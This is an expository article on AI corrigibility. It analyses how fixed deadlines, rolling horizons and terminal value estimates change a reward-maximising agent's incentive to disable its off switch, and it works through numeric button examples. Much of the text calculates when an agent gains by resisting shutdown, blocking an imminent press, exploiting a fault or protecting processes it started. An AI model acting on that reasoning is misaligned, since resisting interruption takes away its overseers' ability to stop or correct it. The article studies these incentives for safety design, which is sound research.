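# Fixed deadlines, rolling horizons and an agent's incentive to resist interruption

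## Objectives, time horizons and interruption

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses its actions to maximise some quantity, called its objective. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, the objective is usually a sum of rewards, which are numbers the agent receives at each step. The agent's time horizon is how far into the future those rewards count. It may end at a fixed date, or it may move forward with the agent so that, for example, the next hundred steps always count.

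The difference between a fixed deadline and a rolling horizon affects how easily people can stop the agent. An agent that earns reward only while it runs loses all later reward when an operator switches it off, and the size of that loss depends on which later steps count. If the loss is large, the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if that means giving up some reward, which may not be worthwhile if the loss is small.

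### The objective as a weighted sum

Rewards at different times need not count equally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use a weight that depends both on when a reward arrives and on when the agent is doing the weighing. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at time k puts on a reward at time t, and r(t) for the reward itself. At time k the agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

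V(k) = d(k, k)·r(k) + d(k, k+1)·r(k+1) + d(k, k+2)·r(k+2) + …

Past rewards drop out, since no choice can alter them.

With a fixed deadline at step m, d(k, t) is 1 for every step t up to and including m and 0 afterwards, regardless of the agent's position k. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls these cases finite-horizon problems, the standard name.

With a rolling horizon of length H, d(k, t) is 1 when t − k is less than H, and 0 otherwise. The present step and the next H − 1 steps count in full, and later steps do not count.

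With geometric discounting, d(k, t) = γ^(t−k), where γ (gamma) is a fixed number below one. The weights never reach zero, but they add up to a finite total, 1/(1 − γ), which makes them convenient for an agent with no end date. Lattimore and Hutter mention another justification, that the weights suit an agent that will die with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterward. They write the weight as γ^t, counting from the agent's first step. The two versions differ only by a factor common to all future rewards, so the same plan comes out best under both.

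The table shows the three sets of weights over the agent's first three steps, with m = 3, H = 3 and γ = 0.9.

| Weighting | Agent stands at | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | step 2 | past | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | step 3 | past | past | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rolling horizon | step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | step 2 | past | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
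| | step 3 | past | past | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric | step 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| | step 2 | past | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| | step 3 | past | past | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

At step 1, the deadline and the rolling horizon are indistinguishable. But an agent with the deadline always values a reward of 5 due at step 4 at 0, while an agent with the rolling horizon values it at 0 at step 1 and at 5 at step 2. The geometric agent values it at about 3.65 at step 1, 4.05 at step 2 and 4.5 at step 3. A jump like the one from 0 to 5 can make an agent drop a plan that it judged best a step earlier. Neither a deadline nor geometric weights can cause this.

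### The effective horizon

Geometric weights never reach zero, so how far ahead they extend has to be defined by convention. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps that contains all but a small share ε (epsilon) of the remaining weight.

Under a deadline at step m, an agent at step t has m − t + 1 steps left, all of equal weight. Its effective horizon is therefore (1 − ε)(m − t + 1), rounded up. If m is 100 and ε is 10%, the effective horizon is 90 steps at step 1, 45 at step 51 and 9 at step 91.

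Under geometric discounting, the share of the weight that lies more than n steps ahead is always γ^n, regardless of the current step. The effective horizon is the smallest n for which γ^n is at most ε, which is log_γ(ε) rounded up. For γ = 0.9 and the same ε of 10%, it is 22 steps, both at step 1 and at step 91. If discounting is counted from the agent's first step, the total remaining weight shrinks over time, but the weight on the next reward shrinks in the same proportion, so the shares don't change. For a rolling horizon, the same definition gives (1 − ε)H, which is also constant.

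Other weightings make the effective horizon grow as the agent ages. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sets the share at one half. He finds that weights of 1/(t(t+1)), with t counted from the agent's first step, give an effective horizon equal to the agent's age. He adds that people seem to plan ahead for perhaps as many years as they have already lived.

Authors use "effective horizon" for different quantities. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan from limited data, takes 1/(1 − γ) as the effective planning horizon. For γ = 0.95 that is 20 steps, compared with 14 under Hutter's threshold of one half and 45 under Leike's definition at 10%. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the term for a property of the task that appears in a bound on how much experience a learning algorithm needs.

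### Horizon and look-ahead

An agent's horizon is part of its objective. It is separate from the agent's look-ahead, which is how far ahead the agent computes before it acts and is often much shorter. For example, a chess program's objective is to win, however many moves that takes, but the program searches only to a fixed depth and, as Hutter describes, uses a heuristic estimate of the position in place of everything beyond that depth.

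*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) gives an example from psychology in which an investor and a trustee play a game that ends at step 10, with no discounting. The simulated players plan 0, 2 or 7 steps ahead, but never past the end of the game. Players who planned 7 steps ahead behaved almost exactly like players who planned 9. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes the same levelling-off for a battery operator trading for profit. Past a certain window length, more information about the future does not increase profit.

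A planner with a short look-ahead can also pursue a long-term objective if it has some estimate of the value beyond that look-ahead. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maximises the discounted rewards of the next few steps plus a learned estimate of the value that follows. In one test environment, agents with look-aheads of 5 and 9 steps ended up performing equally well, though the 9-step agent reached that level sooner. Leike proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a planner that ignores everything beyond the effective horizon misjudges the value of any plan by at most ε, on a scale where the highest possible value is 1.

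The distinction matters for interruption because a short look-ahead can hide an incentive that the objective contains. Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a maze with a tile that lets the agent modify itself so that everything it perceives carries the maximum reward. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, searched the maze for ordinary reward until the tile was within six steps, then went straight to it. Similarly, an agent that leaves its off switch alone may have little to lose from being switched off, or it may not be planning far enough ahead to find the loss. Its behaviour would look the same in both cases until the loss came within its planning range.

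### Interruption and correction

Interruption stops an agent temporarily or permanently without changing its objective, while correction changes the objective and lets the agent keep running. An agent may have reason to resist interruption because it would lose time to pursue its objective, and to resist correction because it would no longer pursue that objective afterwards.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, treat interruption as a temporary override. The operator imposes a policy on the agent, such as stepping back from a cliff or stopping all motion, without changing its reward function. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it in. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns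 from the experience has more reason to stay indoors, which its designers did not want. Even brief interruptions thus reduce the agent's reward, which can affect what it learns.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) give the standard discussion of correction in *Corrigibility*. They consider an agent that maximises a utility function U (a numerical score for outcomes) although its programmers meant to give it another, U*. If the programmers replace U with U*, the agent keeps running with all its abilities but stops working towards U, so the change is bad by the standard of U. The loss is the difference between the U the agent would have achieved and the U that results as a by-product of pursuing U*. This loss is small if the two functions mostly agree, but it can be larger than the loss from shutdown if U* works against U. Both losses build up over the steps that still count, so both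 depend on the horizon.

The literature does not always distinguish the two acts. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts "to alter or turn off the system", among other conditions, and describe shutdown as "a brute form of correction". Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility. Nayebi (2026), restating the conditions, lists correction, shutdown and modification together.

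### What an agent loses when it stops

The argument for expecting an agent to resist interruption makes few assumptions and does not require a survival instinct. If an agent's objective is a sum of rewards that it collects only while it runs, then stopping it removes every reward still to come. Other things being equal, any plan that keeps it running scores higher by exactly those rewards. Soares and colleagues state that an agent with almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can reach higher values of that function by continuing to operate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument does not apply to an agent that has no reward left to collect, or whose rewards arrive whether it runs or not. Later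 work uses theorems to examine how general the incentive is.

Having something to lose does not yet make resistance worthwhile. In the model of Soares and colleagues the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose that some first action costs the agent an amount χ (chi) and lowers the probability of a press by δ (delta). Let v be what the agent gets after that action if nobody presses the button, and c what it gets if somebody does. The action pays when

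δ·(v − c) > χ·(the probability that nobody would have pressed anyway).

The difference v − c is the agent's stake, the amount it would lose, by its own objective, if the operator stopped it. The gain from resisting is the stake multiplied by the change in the probability of being stopped. This is the expected reward the agent saves by resisting, before subtracting any reward it gives up to do so. The gain can be small even when the stake is large, if the operator hardly ever presses the button.

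Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a related choice, in which a robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, or wait and let a person decide whether to press it. Their main result is that a robot that is unsure what the person wants, and treats a press as evidence about it, does better to leave the switch working, provided the person chooses well. They also consider a person who presses at random, in which case the robot never does better by waiting. For example, if an action is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one in five, waiting is worth 8 on average and bypassing the switch is worth 10. They mention a penalty for disabling the switch as a possible extension.

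### The button example

The button example takes the random press, adds the cost, and repeats the choice over many steps. Its rules are these.

- The agent earns a reward of 1 at each step while it runs, and 0 at every step after it has stopped.
- After each step the operator switches the agent off for good with probability p. This probability stays the same throughout, and nothing that the agent does affects it, short of disabling the button.
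- At the start of any step the agent may pay a cost C, in units of reward, to disable the button. This always works, takes no time and lasts for good, so the agent is already safe from the press that might have followed that step.

The agent knows p and C and is certain of its objective, so it learns nothing from a press about what it ought to be doing. This setup therefore excludes the reason for deference that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found. The operator can stop the agent but cannot correct it, and does not punish it for tampering.

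At the start of step k, the agent's stake is the weighted reward it would collect from step k onwards if nothing stopped it. Its gain from resisting is this stake minus the weighted reward it can expect if the button still works. The agent receives the reward for step k in both cases, since the operator acts only after the agent has earned it. Giving up C to resist at step k is better for the agent than never resisting when the gain from resisting at step k is greater than C.

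## Fixed deadlines and the shrinking cost of being interrupted

As an agent approaches a fixed deadline, it has fewer steps left that count, so it loses less if it is interrupted. How quickly this loss shrinks depends on whether the interruption is certain or only possible, and on when the reward arrives.

### The gain from resisting with n steps left

Suppose the agent in the button example has a deadline, with n steps left including the current one. If it disables the button, it collects a reward of 1 at each step, or n in total.

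If it leaves the button working, it still collects the present reward, since the operator acts only afterwards. It collects the next reward with probability 1 − p, the one after that with probability (1 − p)², and the last with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). The expected total is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(n−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p.

The gain from resisting is the difference between the two totals:

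G(n) = n − (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p.

The term n is the agent's stake. In the fraction, (1 − p)^n is the probability that the operator never presses the button in n steps, so the numerator is the probability that the operator presses it at some point. Each step the agent runs brings a press with probability p, so the numerator equals p times the expected number of steps the agent runs. Dividing by p gives that expected number.

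With p = 0.01, the formula gives these values.

| Steps left | Expected reward, button disabled | Expected reward, button working | Gain from resisting | Gain as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 63.4 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 50 | 50 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 20 | 20 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.56 | 0.44 | 4% |

Suppose the agent loses C = 5 by disabling the button. The gain is 5.06 with 34 steps left and 4.77 with 33, so resisting is worthwhile only while at least 34 steps remain. If the deadline is at step 100, resisting is worthwhile up to and including step 67. If the attempt works only half the time, the gain has to exceed 10, so resisting is worthwhile only while at least 49 steps remain.

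### A certain press and a standing risk

If the operator presses the button before the agent collects its current reward, the agent loses all n remaining rewards. This loss is proportional to the time left, so it shrinks as the deadline approaches.

A small standing risk falls faster, because the time left affects it in two ways. As the deadline approaches, the operator has fewer occasions to press, and each press takes away fewer steps. A press after the present step costs n − 1 rewards, a press after the next step costs n − 2, and so on. When p is small, each of these presses has a probability close to p, so the expected loss is about

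p·((n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1) = p·n(n − 1)/2,

or roughly p·n²/2. Halving the time left therefore divides the gain by about four, as it does in the table between 20 steps and 10.

The approximation ignores that the operator can stop the agent only once, so with 100 steps left it gives 50, well above the true 36.6. When n is much larger than 1/p, a press is almost certain before the deadline, and the gain is close to n − 1/p. The gain then falls by about one unit per step and follows the squared pattern only nearer the deadline.

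Setting p·n²/2 equal to C gives a rough threshold of √(2C/p) steps. For p = 0.01 and C = 5 this is 32, close to the exact 34. If the operator presses the button a tenth as often, with p = 0.001, the exact threshold rises to 103 steps, so the agent can tolerate the button for roughly three times as long.

The distinction matters near the end of a run. With 10 steps left, the agent would give up at most 0.44 units of reward to remove the standing risk, but up to 10 to block a press it knows is coming. If either action means giving up 5 units, the agent won't disable the button during its last 33 steps, but it would still block an imminent press if it had time to act and more than 5 steps remained. An operator who sees the agent ignore the button late in a run therefore can't conclude that it will accept being switched off.

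### Resistance at the start

An agent with a deadline becomes safer as it runs if its chance to resist interruption comes late, because the gain from resisting falls as the deadline approaches. An agent that can disable the button from the start will do so then, when the gain is largest.

In a 100-step run with p = 0.01 and C = 5, an agent that disables the button at step 1 gets a total reward of 95. Planning to disable it at step 51 gives an expected reward of 66.7, because the operator may well have stopped the agent by then, and never disabling it gives 63.4. Step 67 is the last step at which disabling the button increases expected reward, and planning to wait until then gives only 0.03 more than never disabling it.

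The reasoning holds for any deadline in this example. Waiting one more step makes a difference only if the operator presses in the meantime. The agent then saves C but loses the n − 1 rewards that would have followed. Whenever resisting is worthwhile, n − 1 is larger than C, so waiting is a mistake. If resisting isn't worthwhile at the start, it never will be, because the gain from it only falls as the deadline approaches.

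*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches the same rule for an agent with geometric discounting and no end date. The agent faces a constant probability of shutdown and a one-time cost of escaping it, and it does best to act immediately or never. Saklakov adds that the analysis becomes more complex if waiting lowers the cost of resistance or makes it more likely to succeed, as it might for an agent whose abilities grow. With a deadline, waiting also shrinks the gain from resisting, so the two effects compete. Suppose that disabling the button costs 40 at step 1 but only 5 from step 51 onwards. The gain is 36.6 at step 1, which is less than the cost, but 10.5 at step 51, which is more than the cost, so the agent resists halfway through.

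The deadline protects the operator if the agent can't reach the button until step 68, when 33 steps remain. In test environments, the agent can often reach it much earlier. In a small grid-based environment in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the episode ends unless the agent disables the off switch within the first two steps. A later deadline doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to disable the switch at that point.

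A longer deadline gives the agent more to gain from resisting at the start, about 900 for a 1,000-step deadline compared with 36.6 for a 100-step one. With a deadline of 33 steps or fewer, the agent never has reason to give up 5 to resist. Short deadlines are therefore safer in this example, but the designer has to know in advance how long the agent will be needed, which Lattimore and Hutter count as a drawback of fixed lifetimes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a reason why designers often can't know this, since the time people are willing to run an agent depends on the quality of its output. A designer who sets a longer deadline to leave a margin gives the agent more to gain from resisting at the start.

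### Reward paid on completion

The calculations so far assume a steady reward of 1 per step, but many tasks are worth something only when finished. Suppose the agent receives 100 at its last step if it completes the task, and nothing before then. Let s be the probability that it succeeds if nobody stops it. Its stake is 100·s, which depends on the time left only through s.

To collect the reward, the agent has to get through n − 1 occasions on which the operator might press the button. Its gain from resisting is therefore

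100·s·(1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)).

The table compares the steady reward with two versions of this case, again with p = 0.01. In one, the agent is certain to succeed. In the other, its estimated chance of success rises from 20% to 95% during a run that goes well.

| Steps left | Gain, steady reward | Gain, success certain (stake always 100) | Estimate of success, rising | Stake, rising estimate | Gain, rising estimate |
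|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6 | 63.0 | 20% | 20 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 38.9 | 50% | 50 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 17.4 | 80% | 80 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 8.6 | 95% | 95 | 8.2 |

When success is certain, the gain from resisting still falls as the deadline approaches, because the operator has fewer chances to press. But a press loses the agent the full 100 whenever it comes, so near the deadline the gain is roughly proportional to the time left, rather than to its square. If resisting reduces the agent's reward by 5, it is worthwhile while at least 7 steps remain, compared with 34 under the steady reward.

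When the estimate of success rises, the stake grows throughout the run. The gain from removing the standing risk rises at first and then falls, while the loss from a certain, immediate press keeps growing. With 10 steps left, that loss is 95, compared with 10 under the steady reward.

Not every run looks like this. An agent with accurate estimates can't expect them to rise on average. If its estimated chance of success starts at 20%, it will fail in four out of five uninterrupted runs, and in those runs its stake falls to zero. Late in a run, the stake is high when the agent is about to succeed.

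Uncertainty about success can also give the agent a reason to wait before resisting. Suppose that it starts with a 20% chance of success, that success is worth 100, and that disabling the button subtracts 5. Disabling it immediately is worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. If the agent will learn for certain after 10 steps whether it will succeed, it can wait and leave the button alone if it is going to fail. It has a 90.4% chance of still running by then and a 20% chance of learning that it will succeed, so waiting is worth 0.904 × 0.2 × 95, or about 17.2. If it has to wait 50 steps to find out, waiting is worth only 11.5, and it does better to resist at the start. The rule of resisting immediately or never therefore assumes that the agent has nothing useful to learn.

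*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small environment where most of these features occur together. An agent has at most 100 steps to cross a grid to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. A tile on its route has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends, and it keeps losing points while it waits. The agent can avoid this by first detouring to a button that disables the interruption.

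*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the direct route as 8 steps and the route past the button as 12. The direct route yields 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, and the route past the button yields 38. An interruption under the 2017 rules leaves the agent with −100. With an even chance of interruption, the direct route averages −29, so the agent gives up 4 units of reward to avoid a 50% chance of losing 142. Much of that loss comes from the continuing step penalty, but even if an interrupted run counted as 0, the direct route would average 21, well below 38. The agent therefore earns more on average by pressing the button before approaching the goal, although the designers wanted it to leave the button alone.

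### Harm after the deadline

An agent with a fixed deadline loses nothing if an operator switches it off after that date. It also loses nothing from anything else that happens after that date, including damage it caused.

Some designers have tried to use this indifference for safety. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an agent that maximises reward only within its current episode of m steps. The agent's computer sits in a sealed room with an operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the rewards for that episode. Gaining power outside therefore can't increase the reward it is maximising. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, adds that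 the agent must also believe this, because if its model of the world wrongly links its rewards to outside events, it may still have a reason to influence them.

The drawback is that the agent has no reason to avoid harm that occurs after the deadline. Suppose an agent with a deadline at step 100 can take a shortcut that earns 1 extra unit of reward but causes damage worth 1,000 units 20 steps later. Even if the designer includes the damage in the reward, the agent refuses the shortcut only up to step 80. From step 81, the damage falls after the deadline, so the agent takes the shortcut. By then it has little incentive to resist a standing risk of shutdown, but it has become more willing to cause this kind of harm.

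Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a remedy for side effects that is relevant to this problem. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other things in the same environment. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can no longer put flowers in the vase. Their method adds a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. When the current task ends, the method scores the agent on how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen new task from the state it has left behind. A vase still falling from a high building at that moment would lower the score, even though it hasn't broken yet.

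If a person is about to eat some food, tasks involving that food will soon become impossible, so the added reward gives the agent an incentive to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by counting only tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. An agent that has been switched off can't complete future tasks, so the added reward may also give it more reason to avoid shutdown, unless the shutdown would also happen under the default policy.

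Another approach is to predict each action's effects over a fixed window of later steps and penalise the harmful ones. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of methods for limiting an agent's effects on the world, points out that the window has to be long enough to include delayed effects. However long the window is, the agent can still ignore damage that comes after it.

Reaching the deadline also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. That requires another design feature, such as a shutdown timer that penalises the agent for continuing to run.

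### When stopping costs the agent nothing

The formula for G(n) assumes that stopping the agent before its deadline reduces what it achieves. For this premise to hold, according to Clark (2026) in *The Veto Variable*, the goal must require the agent to keep operating for some period, and the objective must stay in place during that period. Shutting the agent down earlier then reduces what it achieves, by definition. Clark also identifies goals and circumstances to which the premise doesn't apply.

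One such circumstance is a task that is already finished. If the agent with the completion reward could finish early and collect its 100 at step 60, it would lose nothing from being switched off during the next 40 steps. If it still had a 1% doubt about whether it had finished, it would expect to lose at most 1 from being switched off, which is less than the 5 it would give up by resisting. An agent rewarded for every step it runs would lose reward if switched off at any point before its deadline.

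Work may also continue without the agent. Clark mentions tasks that it can delegate and irreversible processes that it only has to start. Suppose that the agent has set up a program that would go on earning 0.8 per step after a shutdown. The agent then loses only 0.2 per step by being shut down, and its gain from resisting is 0.2·G(n). If resisting reduces its reward by 5, it is worthwhile only while at least 81 steps remain. However, if the operator would switch off the program along with the agent, the gain from resisting returns to the full G(n). An agent that accepts its own shutdown may still have reason to protect the processes it has started.

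Interruption can also benefit the agent. Clark notes that an agent with no doubts about its objective may still expect to make mistakes in pursuing it, and may expect the operator to catch some of them. In the button example, the presses are random, so they don't correct mistakes. With a competent operator, the agent could save more reward by avoiding mistakes than it loses to unnecessary interruptions, and the gain from resisting would then be negative.

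Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related argument about explicit requests to shut down. Like a press in the off-switch game, a request gives the agent information, in this case that continuing may go very badly. Thorstad also argues that an agent may care about respecting people's preferences, which could give it a reason to keep running when nobody objects and a reason to stop when someone asks. A defender of the standard argument can reply that the agent may not care about human preferences at all, but Thorstad argues that this is a further assumption that needs its own defence. The button example makes this assumption explicit by rewarding its agent only for running.

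As a fixed deadline approaches, an agent can need less evidence of a problem to comply with a request to stop. Suppose that continuing normally earns the agent 1 per remaining step, but that if something is wrong it will instead lose 1,000. With 100 steps left, the agent does better to stop if the chance of something being wrong is above about 9%. With 10 steps left, a chance of about 1% is enough, because the agent has less to gain by continuing. This holds only if the agent's objective includes the loss and the loss occurs before the deadline. A warning about damage after the deadline gives the agent no reason to stop, even if the agent believes it.

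## Rolling horizons and the constant cost of being interrupted

An agent with a rolling horizon always counts rewards over the same number of future steps. If its rewards arrive steadily, it would lose as much by being switched off at step 10,000 as at step 1. Its gain from resisting doesn't shrink over time, so the length of the window matters much more than it would for an agent with a deadline.

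### Planning with a moving window

Engineers have long used rolling horizons to run industrial processes, under the names receding-horizon control and model predictive control. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a standard textbook, describe a loop that the controller repeats each time it takes a measurement:

1. Measure the current state of the plant.
2. Use a model of the plant to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over the next h steps.
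3. Carry out the first action and discard the rest.
4. Move the window forward by one step and start again.

Replanning lets the controller correct for disturbances its model did not predict. Rawlings and colleagues trace the method to a 1963 paper by Propoi and a 1967 book by Lee and Markus. Lee and Markus suggested computing a plan very quickly, following it for a short time, then measuring again and computing a new one. Interest surged in 1978, when Richalet and three co-authors advocated the method for process control.

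For a process with no end date, Rawlings and colleagues consider it natural to minimise the cost over the unlimited future, but that problem is usually too hard to solve. The window is finite so that the problem is small enough to solve before the next action is due.

If the plant and the costs stay the same over time, the controller solves the same problem whenever it is in the same state, so it takes the same action. Similarly, in the button example, a rolling-horizon agent faces the same choice at every step and makes it the same way, as long as the agent is running and the button works.

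Some processes have a set end time. A pharmaceutical plant, for instance, may make a fixed quantity of a product in one batch and then reset its equipment. For these processes, engineers use shrinking-horizon control, which Grüne and Palma (2014) analyse in *On the Benefit of Re-optimization in Optimal Control under Perturbations*. The controller still replans at every step, but the end time stays fixed, so each new plan is one step shorter than the last. The best action then depends on the time left as well as the state of the process.

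With a rolling horizon, the stake stays constant because each new plan adds a step that no earlier plan took into account, which replaces the one the agent has just used up. Replanning alone doesn't have this effect, because a controller with a shrinking horizon also replans, but if there are no surprises, each new plan is just the rest of the old one.

### The gain from resisting with a window of h steps

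At every step, a rolling-horizon agent in the button example counts h rewards of 1, so its gain from resisting is G(h), the deadline agent's formula with h in place of the number of steps left.

With p = 0.01 and a window of 20 steps, the gain is 1.8. This is less than C = 5, so disabling the button is never worthwhile, however long the agent runs. With a window of 50 steps, the gain is 10.5, so disabling the button is worthwhile at every step, and the agent does it at the first opportunity.

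The threshold is 34 steps, the same as for the deadline agent. A deadline agent loses its reason to resist once fewer than 34 steps remain. A rolling-horizon agent's window stays the same length throughout the run, so its incentive doesn't change: it never resists with a window of 33 steps and always resists with a window of 34.

The table compares two rolling windows with a deadline at step 100, assuming that the agent is still running and the button still works.

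| Step | Steps left before the deadline | Gain, deadline | Gain, 50-step window | Gain, 20-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 36.6 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 51 | 50 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 67 | 34 | 5.1 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 81 | 20 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 91 | 10 | 0.44 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The deadline agent's stake is the number of steps it has left, and the rolling-horizon agent's stake is h. The two are equal at step 51 for the 50-step window and at step 81 for the 20-step window. Since G rises with the number of steps, the two agents' gains are also equal at that step. The deadline agent has more reason to resist before it, and the rolling-horizon agent has more reason afterwards.

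This matters if the agent can't reach the button until late in the run. From step 68 onwards, the deadline agent no longer has reason to accept a penalty of 5 for disabling the button. An agent with a 50-step window would accept that penalty at its first chance, even after thousands of steps. To deter it, the operator has to keep the penalty above 10.5 for as long as the agent runs.

A short rolling window has an advantage over a fixed deadline when people need the agent for a long time. If they need it for 10,000 steps and set the deadline at step 10,000, the agent's gain from resisting interruption is about 9,900 at the start. With a 20-step window the gain is 1.8, and the designer doesn't have to decide in advance when the agent's work should end.

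### When a large reward enters the window

An agent's loss from being interrupted is constant only if its rewards are steady. Suppose an agent with a 20-step window earns nothing until step 100, when it receives a reward of 100 for finishing a task that it is certain to complete if it keeps running. The agent counts only rewards from the current step and the next 19. Through step 80, the reward lies outside its window, so it would lose nothing by being switched off.

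At step 81 the payment enters the window, so the stake jumps from 0 to 100 and the gain from resisting from 0 to 17.4. The agent now has reason to give up 5 to disable the button, although it had none for the first 80 steps. It ignored the button during those steps, so its behaviour would have given an operator no warning.

This agent also won't make any effort the task requires before step 81, because it doesn't yet count the later reward. A designer would probably add smaller rewards along the way or lengthen the window. Smaller rewards spread what the agent stands to lose from interruption over the run, and a longer window makes the jump in that loss come earlier.

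### Limited objectives and limited computation

An agent may plan 20 steps ahead because its objective counts only the next 20 steps, or because it has a longer objective but can't compute any further. Lattimore and Hutter count game programs that search to a fixed depth as constant-horizon agents, although only the programs' computation is limited.

Suppose the second agent has a deadline at step 100 but ignores everything beyond its look-ahead. Like the first agent, it computes a gain of 1.8 at step 1 and leaves the button alone. But the gain by its own objective is 36.6, so leaving the button alone is a mistake that happens to protect the operator.

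Faster hardware could remove that protection. If the second agent's look-ahead doubles to 40 steps, it computes a gain of 6.9 and disables the button. The first agent would still leave the button alone, because its objective gives no weight to the extra steps it could now compute. A designer who relies on a short window therefore needs to know whether the agent's objective or its computing power sets the limit.

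### Estimating the reward beyond the window

Planners with long objectives usually account for what lies beyond their look-ahead by adding a terminal value, as chess programs do. This is an estimate of the reward still to come from the state where the plan ends.

A terminal value, which estimates the reward to come after the look-ahead window, can restore the agent's full long-run incentive to disable the button. The agent with a deadline at step 100 and a look-ahead of 20 steps has 80 steps left after its first window. If it is still operating then and has disabled the button, it is certain to receive a reward of 80. If the button still works, an accurate estimate of the remaining reward is only 55.2, because the operator may still press it. At step 1, the agent therefore expects a total of 20 + 80 = 100 if it disables the button. If it doesn't, it expects 18.2 within the window and has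 an 81.8% chance of reaching the end of it, for a total of 18.2 + 0.818 × 55.2, or 63.4. Disabling the button gains it 36.6, the same as if it had planned all 100 steps.

The estimate need not be accurate, or contain any information about the button. Suppose it assigns a value V to any agent still running at the end of the window and 0 to one that has stopped. The gain becomes

G(h) + (1 − (1 − p)^h)·V.

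For a 20-step look-ahead, the gain is 1.8 + 0.182·V. With V = 80 the gain is 16.4, and giving up 5 to get it is worthwhile for any V of 18 or more. The V term comes from the difference in estimated value between running and having stopped. If the estimate mistakenly assigned 80 to a stopped agent as well, both plans would receive the 80 and the gain would fall to 1.8.

MuZero, the program introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model of a game and uses it to search ahead. The search covers only part of a long game, so MuZero uses a learned estimate of the position's value to account for the rest. If someone stopped such a program at move 10, it would lose its whole chance of winning, which is worth far more than anything that happens within the moves it has searched.

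Control engineers arrived at the same device while trying to keep a plant stable. Rawlings and colleagues explain that the ideal terminal cost is the lowest cost achievable over the unlimited future. A controller that used it would behave exactly like one with an infinite horizon, however short its window. But an engineer who knew that cost for every state could work out the best action directly, without a moving window. In practice, engineers usually have a good approximation only near the plant's target state, so they often add a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in the region where the approximation holds.

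Dinh, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that these terminal costs and constraints can be very hard to compute for nonlinear processes. They instead keep the moving window but transform time in its final element so that this element covers an infinite horizon. Such a controller's objective has no end, so we could infer little from the time left in the window about how much the controller would lose by being interrupted.

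### What a short window leaves unprotected

The 20-step agent has no terminal value and no objective beyond its window, and it never gives up 5 units of reward to remove a 1% risk. But at every step, it would lose 20 units if it were interrupted. If it learns that the operator is about to press the button before it collects its next reward, it does better to give up 5 units to block the press and keep the 20. The rolling-horizon agent has this reason to resist for as long as it runs, whereas a deadline agent no longer has it in its last five steps.

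Whether the agent leaves the button alone also depends on how often the operator presses it. If the probability of a press rises from 1% to 3.2% per step, the gain from disabling it over a 20-step window rises from 1.8 to 5.1, and the agent disables the button. The agent also disables it if a fault lowers the cost of doing so to 1. Over a very long run, even a rare fault is likely to occur eventually, and the agent's reason to exploit it will be as strong as at the start.

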